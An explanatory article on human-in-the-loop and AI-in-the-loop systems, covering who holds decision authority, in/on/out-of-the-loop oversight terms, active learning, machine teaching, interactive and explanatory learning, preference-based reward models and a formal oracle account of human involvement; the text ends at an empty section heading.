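# Human-in-the-loop and human-centred AI: control, trust and who makes the decision

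## What human-in-the-loop and human-centred AI mean

Human-in-the-loop AI is a broad term for systems in which a machine-learning model and a person both contribute to a result. The person may label the data the model learns from, correct its output, approve its proposals, or consider its advice before deciding. Researchers, engineers and lawyers use the term for all of these roles, but disagree about which ones it properly describes. Human-centred AI is a wider term for designing AI around people's goals, control and responsibility.

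### Two systems that look alike

*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) starts from two examples. In the first, people intervene in a video recommendation system, either as allies who flag inappropriate content or as adversaries who deliberately feed it bad content. The system uses this feedback to optimise its internal function and picks what to show. In the second, a physician prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient for pain from a knee injury. An AI system points out the diabetes and suggests that she reconsider, since steroids tend to raise blood sugar. She may answer that the acute pain comes first, or she may realise that the patient never mentioned the diabetes and change the prescription.

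The video recommender and the clinical system both take in information from a person, recompute and put out a suggestion. They differ in who has decision authority, which is the power to settle what happens rather than only influence what a model learns. The people who correct the recommender may influence it a good deal, but the software picks the next video, whereas in the clinic the physician picks the treatment. A rough test for telling the two apart is whether the person's task would remain without the AI. The physician would still treat the knee, perhaps more slowly or less safely, but the people correcting the recommender would have nothing to correct.

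Natarajan and colleagues use the term *human-in-the-loop system* only for cases like the recommender, where the AI drives the process and a person supplies labels, corrections or approvals. They call the clinic an *AI-in-the-loop system* because a person directs the work and makes the decision, while the AI supplies analysis, options or warnings. They argue that researchers label many AI-in-the-loop systems as human-in-the-loop and then judge them by the wrong criteria. They list three differences between the two kinds of system.

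| | Human-in-the-loop system | AI-in-the-loop system |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A largely autonomous AI, which may ask people for specific help | A person, into whose decision process the AI intervenes |
| Source of bias | Mainly historical data and the domain knowledge built into the model | Data and model, and also the way people interpret the output |
| Evaluation | The model's accuracy, precision and recall | The whole process: the interaction, its goals, fairness, the effect on outcomes |

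(Precision is the share of a model's alarms that are right; recall is the share of real cases that it catches.)

People can play several roles in a human-in-the-loop system. In active learning, the model selects examples for a person to label. The person is called an oracle, and the algorithm usually treats their answers as correct. In machine teaching, a person chooses examples, features or rules that will help the model learn. In interactive machine learning, a person repeatedly makes small corrections to the model's output and sees the effect of each one immediately.

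A person may also be involved after training, through deferral, a rule by which the model hands over a case instead of deciding it. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) defines the human-in-the-loop model by this kind of deferral, with the AI working alone and passing on exceptions and low-confidence cases. The planning system it describes instead follows the AI-in-the-loop model, because planning decisions have legal and social consequences and the designers wanted a professional to remain accountable for them.

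The adversary in the video example shows what can go wrong when the AI decides. The system needs to estimate credibility, meaning how far a source of information, whether a person or a dataset, deserves to be believed on a given question. When a person decides, much of the danger lies in how that person uses the AI's output. Cheng and Cheng (2026), who adopt the distinction for AI agents in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, name misinterpretation and over-reliance as the typical risks of AI-in-the-loop systems. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Designers hope instead for appropriate reliance, where the physician heeds the warning when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

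### Turning the phrase around

The slogan "AI in the loop" comes from a conference at Stanford University on November 15, 2022. The programme, Stanford HAI's *2022 HAI Fall Conference on AI in the Loop* (2022), summarised the idea as "Humans are in charge; AI is 'in-the-loop.'" In *AI in the Loop* (2022), an article announcing the event for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Shana Lynch wrote that practitioners usually use "human in the loop" to mean a model that runs with minimal human influence, though a person may occasionally be consulted before a final decision. Russ Altman, a professor of bioengineering and medicine who hosted the conference with the computer scientist James Landay, argued that human control should be the rule and autonomous systems a rare exception for special circumstances. He preferred "a doctor who has a useful AI assistant" and a person who drives with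 the car's support, while others talked of technology good enough to make the diagnosis or fly the plane.

In November 2019, Green and Chen had already described "algorithm-in-the-loop" settings, in which a model informs people but a person makes the final decision, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. Their cases were judges who consult a risk score before releasing a defendant and lenders who consult one before granting a loan. A few months later, in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2020) wrote that the human-in-the-loop approach uses people to improve algorithms, while theirs uses algorithms to improve people's decisions. They concluded that evaluations of their approach should measure the human's decision.

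Altman's default concerns who ought to decide, for AI systems in general. Natarajan and colleagues want designers first to establish who does decide, and they accept that this can be the AI in a well-defined context. They suggest that finding interactions between drugs is well enough understood to automate, while general medical diagnosis is not. The first task is part of the second, so the same hospital may reasonably have some systems in which the AI decides and others in which a person does.

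### In, on and out of the loop

Control engineers use "human in the loop" in an older sense. In *Humanwashing*, a critique of the loop metaphor, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point to a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea machines by Thomas Sheridan and co-authors, which may contain one of the earliest drawings of such a loop. A sensor sends signals to a controller, which sends instructions to an actuator, all without a person. If the circuit is extended to include an operator who can monitor or reprogram the machine, a human is literally in the loop.

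The engineering vocabulary that came later sorts systems by what the machine may do without asking. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, define three positions:

- With a human *in* the loop, the system takes no action until a human approves it. This suits decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory.
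- With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts independently while a human follows its status and gives guidance. This suits cases in which people would be too slow to approve every step.
- With the human *out of* the loop, the machine acts alone, perhaps after some initial guidance. This may be the only choice where regular communication is impossible.

The military definition is close to Hobbs and Li's, but the human decision that matters is the choice of target rather than the approval of each action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the three labels to the categories in the US directive on autonomous weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that an operator has selected, which includes some "fire and forget" missiles that need no further approval on the way. A human on the loop can monitor an engagement and halt it. With the human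 out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish sharply between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux call the first a gate and the second a switch. They illustrate the difference with two adjacent levels on a widely used scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. If the operator has fallen asleep, the computer carries out its suggestion at level 6 but not at level 5.

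European law contains both ideas, but its wording does not always distinguish them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and lawyers widely read it as asking for a human in the decision chain, which is a gate. Article 14 of the AI Act asks for effective oversight of high-risk systems, which Baum and Laux take to mean a switch and a person prepared and able to use it. In 2019 an EU expert group issued guidelines on trustworthy AI. The European Commission presents "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command" as three ways to ensure oversight, but the guidelines, as quoted by the law firm Kramer Levin, define the first as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle". A capability to intervene is a switch, so by Baum and Laux's test the guidelines' "human-in-the-loop" could well be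 a human on the loop.

The two examples from Natarajan and colleagues also get different labels under the engineers' test. The clinic issues no prescription without the physician, so by that test she is in the loop in the strictest sense, but Natarajan and colleagues say the *AI* is in the loop. The recommender keeps showing videos whether or not anybody complains, so an engineer would put the people who correct it on the loop at most, but Natarajan and colleagues call it a human-in-the-loop system. Neither side is mistaken, because the engineers ask whether the machine can act without a person, while Natarajan and colleagues ask who is running the process.

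Part of the confusion is over whether "human-in-the-loop" refers to training a system or using it. In machine learning the phrase often refers to training, where a model goes through a literal cycle of output, correction and improvement. Baum and Laux confine their definitions to systems in operation. Wilson and colleagues find the Natarajan distinction useful but would gladly drop the loop metaphor, and they advise readers who meet the phrase to ask whether the context is learning or decision-making. This is good advice, though some systems do both. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) describes industrial systems in which software recommends an action and only the operator may carry it out, while the operator's feedback also provides labels for retraining the diagnostic model.

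Other recent writers use "human-in-the-loop" in a way that directly contradicts Natarajan and colleagues. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a survey study of public attitudes, it means that the human keeps primary decision-making authority. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also uses it to mean that people make the final decision and the value judgements. Technology companies use the phrase even more loosely. Axios' *“Humans in the loop” make AI work, for now* collected three meanings from them: the AI assists a person, the AI hands over at key moments, or a person checks the finished work. Its example of a handover was OpenAI's Operator, an agent that booked restaurants and bought tickets online but returned control to the user for passwords and payment details.

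The right label also depends on which decision is being described. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm every lane change, reroutes around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver can influence the braking only by adjusting its settings beforehand, where the car permits that. A buyer or a court would therefore learn very little about the driver's control from hearing the whole car called "human-in-the-loop".

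Systems in which a human approves the AI's output are hard to place in any two-way division. Natarajan and colleagues class fraud detection as automation because the AI analyses the transactions and flags the suspicious ones, even though humans then confirm them. But if the bank cannot block an account without that confirmation, one could fairly say that an employee decides and the AI advises. Which description fits better depends on how much the employee can see and how often they reject a flag, and the label doesn't specify either. From here on, *human-in-the-loop system* means an AI-driven process with human input, as Natarajan and colleagues use the term, unless otherwise noted.

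### Human-centred AI is about more than who decides

AI-in-the-loop systems are one way to carry out human-centred AI, a much broader design approach. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject, describes the aim as AI that augments and empowers people instead of harming or replacing them. Xu's framework asks designers to work on technology, human factors and ethics together. A product may do harm if its designers neglect ethics, and few people will adopt it if they neglect human factors, such as whether users can understand and control it. A later version of the framework extends the task from a single user and machine to organisations, groups of interacting systems and society.

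Xu holds that humans must keep ultimate authority over AI, but this is only one of many requirements in this scheme. It also does not rule out extensive automation. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats the degree of automation and the degree of human control as separate scales, so a design can score high on both.

Landay's account also covers people whom a system affects but who never use it. In a lecture, Stanford HAI's *“AI For Good” Isn’t Good Enough* (2024), Landay combined three kinds of design. User-centred design means testing a product with the people who will operate it, community-centred design means involving the affected community early, and society-centred design means trying to forecast larger effects throughout a project. The physician in the clinic is a user, but her patients and the people whose records trained the warning system are not. The system can serve them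 badly even if she makes the final decision on every prescription.

Two cases from the 2022 conference, which The Stanford Daily reported, show how little it may help to give people the final decision. Landay said that AI experts built hundreds of models during the COVID-19 pandemic to diagnose the disease or predict patients' risk. A team led by the epidemiologist Laure Wynants assessed 232 of them and found none fit for clinical use and only two promising enough to develop further. Full authority to accept or reject the models' advice would not have helped a doctor. Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University spoke about hotel and restaurant work, where many existing tools, from drink-making robots to inventory software, had given employees more work and left them less able to do the social side of the job, which they valued. A right to overrule the software would not undo these changes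 to their jobs.

This breadth makes human-centred AI a less precise term. Checking whether a system is human-centred is harder than finding out whether it will act without a person's approval, which is usually possible. Altman expected the conference's own speakers to disagree about whether engineers could work from a clear set of design principles or whether somebody would have to judge each system case by case.

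## Interactive machine learning: who chooses what the model learns from

Training a model with human help involves three jobs: picking the examples, supplying the right answers, and deciding when the model is good enough. Active learning, machine teaching and interactive machine learning divide these jobs differently.

| | Who picks the example | Who supplies the answer | Who decides when to stop |
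|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | The algorithm | A person, as oracle | Whoever set the budget for labels or the target accuracy |
| Machine teaching | A person who has the learner in mind | The same person | The teacher |
| Interactive machine learning | Usually a person who has just seen the model's output | The same person | The person, once the output looks right |

Suppose a spam filter gives a lottery notice a 0.97 probability of being spam, a shop's newsletter 0.52 and a supplier's invoice 0.03. The invoice is a fraud, so the filter is very confident in a wrong prediction. An active-learning algorithm would typically select the newsletter for a person to label. A person reading down the list might well ignore the newsletter and correct the invoice.

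### When the algorithm picks

Active learning starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. The algorithm trains a model, estimates how useful each missing label would be, and asks a person for the most useful one. It then retrains the model and repeats the cycle. It aims to reach a given accuracy with few labels, since labelling takes people's time. In principle the cycle can go on indefinitely, as Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues (2021) point out in *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching*, so somebody has to set a limit.

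The best-known way to choose is uncertainty sampling, which selects the item whose label the model is least sure of. One measure of uncertainty is entropy, counted in bits:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the probability of spam. Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit when *p* is 0.5. The newsletter has an entropy of 0.999 bits, while the lottery notice and the invoice have 0.19 bits each. The rule cannot distinguish the correct confident score from the wrong one, because it uses only the model's probabilities. The mistake can be detected only once the true labels are known. A standard measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. This is about 1 bit for the newsletter, whichever label is correct, and 5.1 bits for the invoice.

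*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026), a critical review of how models learn from corrections, describes a more refined rule called BALD, which compares many candidate models that are plausible given the labels so far. The score is the entropy of their combined prediction minus the average entropy of each candidate's own prediction. If every candidate gives the newsletter a 0.52 probability of being spam, perhaps because people disagree about whether shop newsletters are spam, the score is zero and the algorithm asks about something else. If about half the candidates give it a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0, the score is close to 1 bit. BALD would still be unlikely to pick the invoice, because the score can never exceed the entropy of the combined prediction, which is only 0.19 bits for the invoice.

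Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, showed how this blind spot can affect a whole training run. They made an artificial dataset of 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 small clusters on a grid. A model trained on points from only a few of the red clusters classified the rest of the space as blue. Uncertainty sampling then selected points at the edges of the red clusters already found and left many others unexplored.

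This also misleads the person who answers the questions. They see the model improve in the region the questions come from and may conclude that it works everywhere. Popordanoska and colleagues call this narrative bias. To counter it, they summarised the whole model as ten clusters, each with its predicted label, and let the person look for a mistake to correct. This worked well in their first tests, but they simulated the users, and in the most favourable condition the simulated user always found the cluster with the most errors. A real person could misread the summary, or the summary could be too crude to reveal the error.

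### When the person picks

In machine teaching, someone who already knows the answer chooses the examples, which can reduce the number the learner needs. Suppose that 1,000 messages are ranked by some score, that every message above a certain point is spam and every message below it is not, and that the learner only has to find that point. To do this, it needs the labels of the two messages on either side of the point. If labels arrive in random order, the learner will need about 667 of them on average before it has both. An active learner can ask about the middle message, discard half the range and repeat, which takes 10 questions. A teacher who knows where the point lies can show the learner just those two messages. Theorists call the number of examples needed to teach a concept its teaching dimension, which in this case is two.

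Such a teacher knows both the right answer and how the learner generalises from examples, and few people know both. Engineers therefore use the term "machine teaching" more broadly. Natarajan and colleagues describe it as a discipline modelled on programming, in which experts split a problem into parts and keep track of versions, so that they can build useful models from little data without being specialists in machine learning.

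Göpfert and colleagues studied people who start with no knowledge of the algorithm. They had 800 users teach one of two simple algorithms to reproduce a map with three coloured regions by picking points on the map. After each point, the screen showed the algorithm's current boundaries on top of the true ones. Users could work out what made a good example by watching how each point changed the boundaries. Göpfert and colleagues call this active teaching.

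Immediate feedback of this kind also defines interactive machine learning. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) contrasts it with an ordinary project in which specialists grouped protein structures for a team of biochemists. At each meeting the biochemists would object that two proteins belonged together or that a cluster was too small, and the specialists would adjust the parameters and bring a new grouping to the next meeting. In interactive machine learning the updates are "rapid, focused, and incremental". The model changes as soon as the person gives input, only one aspect of it changes, and the change is small. People can therefore see the effect of each correction before choosing the next.

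Interactive training may change the person as much as the model. Amershi and colleagues describe the Wekinator, a program with which musicians train a neural network to turn gestures into sounds. Students who used it learned to give cleaner examples, and some adjusted their goals to what the system could do. A professional cellist training it to recognise her bowing found that her articulation was less precise than she had thought. Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) note in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* that users of such systems rely on their own assessment of the model to decide how to improve it. In practice, this also lets them decide when to stop and what counts as success.

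### What happened when researchers tried it with people

Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen brought the term into the study of human-computer interaction with *Interactive machine learning* (2003). Their program, Crayons, let people with no background in machine learning build image classifiers by painting. A user might brush over part of a hand and part of the background, look at how the program then divided the whole image, and paint over the places where it was wrong. Most users said they were looking for the misclassified parts.

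Sporring gives the results of a comparison in which ten people trained classifiers with two learning algorithms until each classifier agreed with a reference classifier on more than 97.5% of the image. On a skin-recognition task, the algorithm that generalised better took an average of 3 minutes 6 seconds in one group and 3 minutes 51 seconds in the other, which used the algorithms in the opposite order. The algorithm that fitted each update faster took 10 minutes 35 seconds and 10 minutes 26 seconds. People finished sooner using the algorithm with slower updates because it needed less correction overall. Fails and Olsen reported no significance tests, and the gap was smaller on simpler tasks. Still, the result is an early sign that designers shouldn't aim only for rapid updates.

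Active learning had a different problem with people. Researchers had mostly tested it with an automated oracle, which never gets bored. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, instead had 24 people teach a humanoid robot named Simon. The teachers put together pairs of paper shapes and told Simon whether each pair was, for example, a house, which meant a pink triangle on top of a square. The software kept track of all the rules that best fitted the examples so far. When Simon asked for a pair, the software chose one on which those rules disagreed most, because the answer would eliminate as many of them as possible. Everyone taught in four modes:

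- Simon asked no questions.
- Simon asked a question after every example.
- Simon asked only when the last example had added nothing or when few useful examples were left.
- Simon asked only when the teacher said, "do you have any questions?"

When Simon asked no questions, only six of the 24 people taught it the exact concept. Questions of any kind improved accuracy and reduced the number of examples needed, and Cakmak and colleagues found no significant difference between constant and occasional questions. The teachers preferred being asked questions, but constant questions gave them the least sense of control, and some disliked being bombarded. According to the summary by Amershi and colleagues, people found the stream of questions annoying and said it made them "turn their brain off". When Cakmak and colleagues made the teachers choose between the two occasional modes, two thirds preferred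 to decide when Simon could ask.

The comparison with no questions is less reliable. Everyone taught in that mode first, and each mode was always paired with the same concept, so practice or an easier concept could explain part of the improvement. The concepts were also very simple, and harder ones might have shown a difference between constant and occasional questions.

The teachers decided when to stop, and they often misjudged it. When Simon asked no questions, they overestimated what it had learned, which leads people to stop too early. When it did ask questions, their estimates were more accurate but too low, so they kept teaching after Simon had learned the concept, and the questions saved no significant time. This greater accuracy partly supports an idea in an earlier pilot study, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz's *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, that a learner's questions reveal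 where it is uncertain.

People also give feedback in ways that algorithms do not expect. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Amershi and colleagues report that Thomaz and Breazeal, and later Knox and Stone, found that human teachers give far more positive rewards than negative ones. This can lead an agent to avoid its goal. Suppose a teacher gives a simulated frog an average of +1 for every step, however clumsy, and +5 for reaching the water, which ends the session. A frog that maximises its total reward will collect more by hopping about on land indefinitely. Knox and Stone found that many agents trained by people did learn to avoid the goal. An agent that counts only immediate reward doesn't have this problem, but it copes less well when its surroundings change. In 2013, Knox and Stone published a method that could use long-term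 human reward successfully.

Thomaz and Breazeal also noticed that people rewarded objects the agent had not yet used, such as an empty bowl within its reach. These people were trying to tell the agent what to do next, although their instructions had ruled this out. When the researchers changed the interface and the algorithm to accept such hints, the agent learned significantly better.

### What the evidence supports now

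Sporring's review, from October 2026, covers image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object such as a root, a heart or a tumour. Segmentation is a demanding test for interactive learning because experts need the outlines anyway and drawing them by hand is slow. Sporring stresses that a correction can improve the segmentation of the current image or improve the model for later images, and that a study showing one of these benefits has not shown the other.

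Two of the developers of RootPainter, a program for analysing plant images, compared training a model by correcting its mistakes with training it on images labelled densely from scratch. Theirs is one of the few comparisons that gave both methods equal time. They trained models on three sets of images, used them to take measurements from new images, and compared these with the correct values. The average R², on which 1 is a perfect match, was 0.80 after corrections and 0.75 after dense labelling, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.07. The difference was not statistically significant, and corrections always came first, so the order could have affected the outcome. Sporring says the comparison establishes neither that corrections are better nor that the two methods are equally good.

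In *RootPainter3D* (2021), a successor for medical scans, a physician outlined hearts for radiotherapy while the model learned from the corrections. The last ten hearts took an average of 2 minutes 2 seconds each, compared with 7 minutes 1 second using the ordinary manual tool. But there were 933 hearts in all, and the early ones took longer. The final times also exclude the work of training the model and every pause of 20 seconds or more. The method might therefore save a hospital a great deal of time on a thousand scans but none on thirty.

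Other studies in the review suggest that how effort is measured matters. For one image category, an annotator using Cellpose 2.0, a program for outlining cells, had to draw 167 objects when correcting a pretrained model, compared with 663 when labelling everything beforehand. Correcting a model that started from scratch took 370, so much of the saving came from pretraining. In a study of microscopy images, five annotators worked equally fast with two tools, at 0.7 seconds per object, but the tool that gave slightly better outlines led to a worse model. That model scored an average of 0.42 on new images, against 0.51 for the other. The study was too small to establish the reversal firmly, but it is a good reason to test the trained model separately.

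The evidence for letting the algorithm choose is also mixed. In one simulation, a rule that considered both uncertainty and expected labelling cost reached 95% of full performance for 17% of the labelling cost, about half of what was needed when selecting by uncertainty alone. In a study of medical scans, a rule that combined uncertainty with the size of the organ or tumour needed fewer rounds than random selection, but selecting by uncertainty alone sometimes did worse than random.

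If people choose what to correct, their choices might be informative. Someone who skips the newsletter to correct the invoice reveals something about which errors they consider serious. Some learning algorithms try to use this by modelling why a teacher picked one example over another, but the benefit can disappear if the teacher doesn't behave as the model assumes. Sporring considers it an open question whether such modelling would help with real corrections.

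Learning from what people leave alone is even riskier. If people correct only real errors, the share of items they correct equals the error rate times the chance that they notice and mark an error. A user who corrects 2% of a filter's decisions may have caught every mistake of a filter that is wrong 2% of the time, or one in ten of the mistakes of a filter that is wrong 20% of the time. The record of corrections looks the same in both cases, so somebody has to check a random sample of the uncorrected decisions to tell them apart.

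### More than right and wrong

Labels are easy for an algorithm to use, but people often want to give other kinds of feedback. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment by Stumpf and colleagues, who gave people paper mock-ups of an email classifier and let them correct it in any way they liked. The participants gave about 500 pieces of feedback, in which they proposed new features, changed the importance of existing ones, and altered which information the classifier extracted from the text. A learner can also request feedback other than labels. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, by Cakmak and Thomaz, distinguishes between questions about labels, requests for a demonstration, and questions about which features matter.

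The results depend heavily on the teacher. In Chhibber and Law's *Towards Teachable Conversational Agents* (2021), sixty crowdworkers taught a chatbot to sort news articles into four categories by naming relevant and irrelevant words. The chatbot used naive Bayes, which multiplies the probabilities of a document's words under each category and picks the category with the highest result. It estimated those probabilities only from words mentioned in the conversation. Performance started at around 20%. The most successful teachers raised it to about 70%, while the least successful lowered it to 10%. Simply teaching more words did not help, and performance tended to fall as people added more words that weren't in the article.

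In explanatory interactive learning, people correct the model's reasons as well as its answers. Suppose the filter gives the lottery notice 0.97 mainly because it contains the word "unsubscribe", which is also in most legitimate newsletters. Labelling the notice "spam" would confirm the correct answer but leave the bad reason in place. In Popordanoska and colleagues' version, the algorithm picks a message and shows the person the model's prediction and the words that contributed most to it. The person supplies the right label and crosses out any word that shouldn't count. The program converts these corrections into training data, retrains the model and repeats the process until no questions remain or the model is good enough.

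There are two ways to do the conversion. The program can add copies of the message that have the same label but a different word in place of "unsubscribe", so that the word stops being a useful clue. Or it can penalise the model for relying on the word. A common form of the second method comes from work by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez in 2017. Without the usual extra term that keeps the model's weights small, the loss that training tries to minimise is

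$$L(\theta) = -\sum_n \log p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n) + \lambda \sum_n \sum_d \left( A_{nd} \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_\theta(k \mid x_n) \right)^2$$

The first part penalises wrong answers and is large when the model, with parameters θ, gives a low probability to the correct label *y* of message *x*. The second part penalises wrong reasons. *A* is 1 for each feature *d* that the person crossed out in message *n* and 0 for all the others. The derivative measures how much the sum of the model's log-probabilities over the possible labels *k* would change if that feature changed slightly. The second part therefore penalises the model for every crossed-out word that still affects its output. The developer normally chooses the number λ, which sets the weight of the second part relative to the first.

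Popordanoska and colleagues cite a study on plant images in which this approach helped experts get models that were right for the right reasons. For image models, the explanation is often a saliency map, an overlay marking the parts of a picture that most affected the result. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes how people can use these maps to steer a model. Whether this feedback improves the model is a separate question from how it changes people's trust in it.

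Developers of language models rely on another kind of input, the preference rating. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

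If A scores 2 points more than B, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, a rater who likes everything does no harm, unlike the frog's generous teacher.

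People who rate a model's answers have a limited role in training it. The developer usually picks the prompts, a model writes the answers, and the developer decides when there are enough ratings. A rater may never see how a particular choice changed the model. This is human feedback, but in Amershi and colleagues' terms it is hardly interactive learning, because the updates are neither rapid nor focused from the rater's point of view.

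### How quick corrections can harm the whole model

Rapid feedback encourages people to fix whatever is in front of them. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) tested whether this improves the model as a whole. Each of the 25 participants, who had some training or experience in machine learning, worked with a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They went through 56 words one at a time and decided whether the model should use each one. Before each decision, they saw how the model would score with and without the word on a development set of 100 reviews. If they removed the word, the model retrained. Wu and colleagues then tested each final model on 2,500 reviews that had not been used in these decisions.

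The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. On the development set, average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807, so the participants had good reason to think they were helping. On the test set, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. That fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.230), so the experiment shows that the edits brought no reliable improvement, but not that they made the models worse. Some participants ended up with a better model, but even their scores went up and down along the way, and Wu and colleagues could not find what these participants had done differently.

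A gain on 100 reviews that vanishes on 2,500 is typical of overfitting, in which a model adapts to the peculiarities of a small sample. People add to the overfitting when they keep choosing whatever improves the score on that sample. The participants also gave more weight to whether a word sounded positive or negative to them than to the score. Wu and colleagues then simulated 97,200 training runs with different datasets, algorithms and editing strategies. They found no significant improvement on unseen data with any strategy. The edits helped in a few cases, but only with models that were still poor afterwards.

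These results are about adding and removing features in text classification, and Wu and colleagues expect that additional labels would usually help. In the spam filter, marking the fake invoice as spam adds a true fact to the training data, whereas telling the filter to ignore the word "invoice" changes how it treats every message with that word. Labels can also cause problems, since a person who labels only striking mistakes gives the filter a very unrepresentative sample of mail. Earlier researchers had found that choosing features did help when there were 50 or fewer training documents, though they didn't keep a separate test set. Wu and colleagues suggest showing people an overview of the model before inviting changes, and using people's knowledge for larger tasks, such as checking the quality of the training data.

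People can make the same mistake when they choose what a model should predict. Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, such as past spending on care in place of illness. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (2025) reports an experiment in which 20 people constructed proxies. A strategy that put the model's performance first made them faster, but also drew them towards proxies that a model could predict well but that did not match the application's goal.

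### The recommender is an example of both

Amershi and colleagues suggest that recommender systems are perhaps the most familiar examples of interactive machine learning. A listener likes or dislikes a song, the service promptly adjusts its suggestions, and the listener can try to correct them if they get worse. They include only deliberate feedback, and leave out systems that learn from people's clicks without their knowledge. But Natarajan and colleagues use a recommender as their example of a system with the AI in charge. The difficulty of saying who is in charge also shows in their own article, which discusses active learning and machine teaching under human-in-the-loop systems but places interactive machine learning under AI-in-the-loop systems, as a step towards shared control.

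The two descriptions of the recommender are compatible, because a person can influence a model's training without having authority over the decisions made with it. The term "interactive" refers to how a person can change the model, not to who acts on its output. The physician who used RootPainter3D trained a model through much the same cycle as the listener, but also decided the final outline of every heart. The same training method can therefore be used in either kind of system.

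The same is true of the spam filter. Correcting the fake invoice raises the scores of similar messages, but it does not determine what happens to a message that scores 0.6. That depends on a threshold, which reflects how many real messages somebody is willing to lose to stop one more fraud. People who can only mark messages as spam may never have a say in where the threshold lies, but a tool can give them one. Amershi and colleagues describe ManiMatrix, which displayed a table of a classifier's errors and let people ask for fewer of one kind while accepting more of another. Novices quickly learned to use it.

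## How decision authority is divided between person and machine

An exact account of who decides has to cover when a person can step in and what their answer can change. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) give such an account in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a program can solve. They treat the person as an oracle that a program consults and call all such systems "human-in-the-loop", whether the person or the program is in charge.

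### The person as an oracle

An oracle machine is an ordinary program except that, at certain steps, it writes a question on a separate tape and an outside source instantly replaces the question with an answer. The program then continues by its own fixed rules. Mathematicians use oracle machines to study what a program could compute with help on a problem it cannot solve alone. In Chiodo and colleagues' version, a person provides the answers. The developer writes the program and decides when it sends a question, but does not know what the person will answer. A developer who knew the answer could write it into the code, and the program would not need the person.

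Chiodo and colleagues allow the oracle, the person who answers the program's questions, to be wrong. Active learning usually assumes the oracle is correct. In their account, the oracle may be tired, change their mind, or choose each day's moral standards by flipping a coin, and the program only has to use the answer. People may also interrupt without being asked, which has the same effect on the computation as answering a question, and they may enter a stop sign that halts the program without a result.

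Some of the questions a program asks a person make no difference to its result. Chiodo and colleagues call a question a *real query* if the answer can send the program down different paths and at least two different results are still possible afterwards. Halting the program does not count as a result. Suppose a route planner asks a driver whether to avoid motorways, but only one road leads to the destination. The program may do a different calculation for each answer, but it will propose the same road, so the question is not a real query. Whether a question is real can also depend on the other questions. If a program has to guess the sum of two unknown whole numbers, learning that one of them is even rules nothing out, but learning that both are even rules out every odd sum.

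Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three set-ups by their real queries, and illustrate each with a route planner:

- *Trivial monitoring* has no real queries. The driver enters a start and a destination, and the planner proposes one route. The driver can take it or ignore it, but cannot affect how the planner arrives at it.
- *Endpoint action* has exactly one real query, and the answer is the result. The planner offers several routes with labels such as "fastest", "most fuel efficient" and "passes fuel stations regularly", and the driver picks one.
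- *Involved interaction* has more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver types "I want to visit my sibling". The planner asks when, does some calculation, asks what the driver needs to bring, calculates again, and asks whether anyone else is coming. It may end with a route, but it may also suggest the train, a date closer to the sibling's birthday, or staying at home because of the weather.

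Natarajan and colleagues list route planning as a task to automate with little human input. That fits a planner that only has to connect two points. But in the conversation about the sibling, the driver's answers also help determine whether the drive happens at all.

### Why more exchanges might be better, and what they cost

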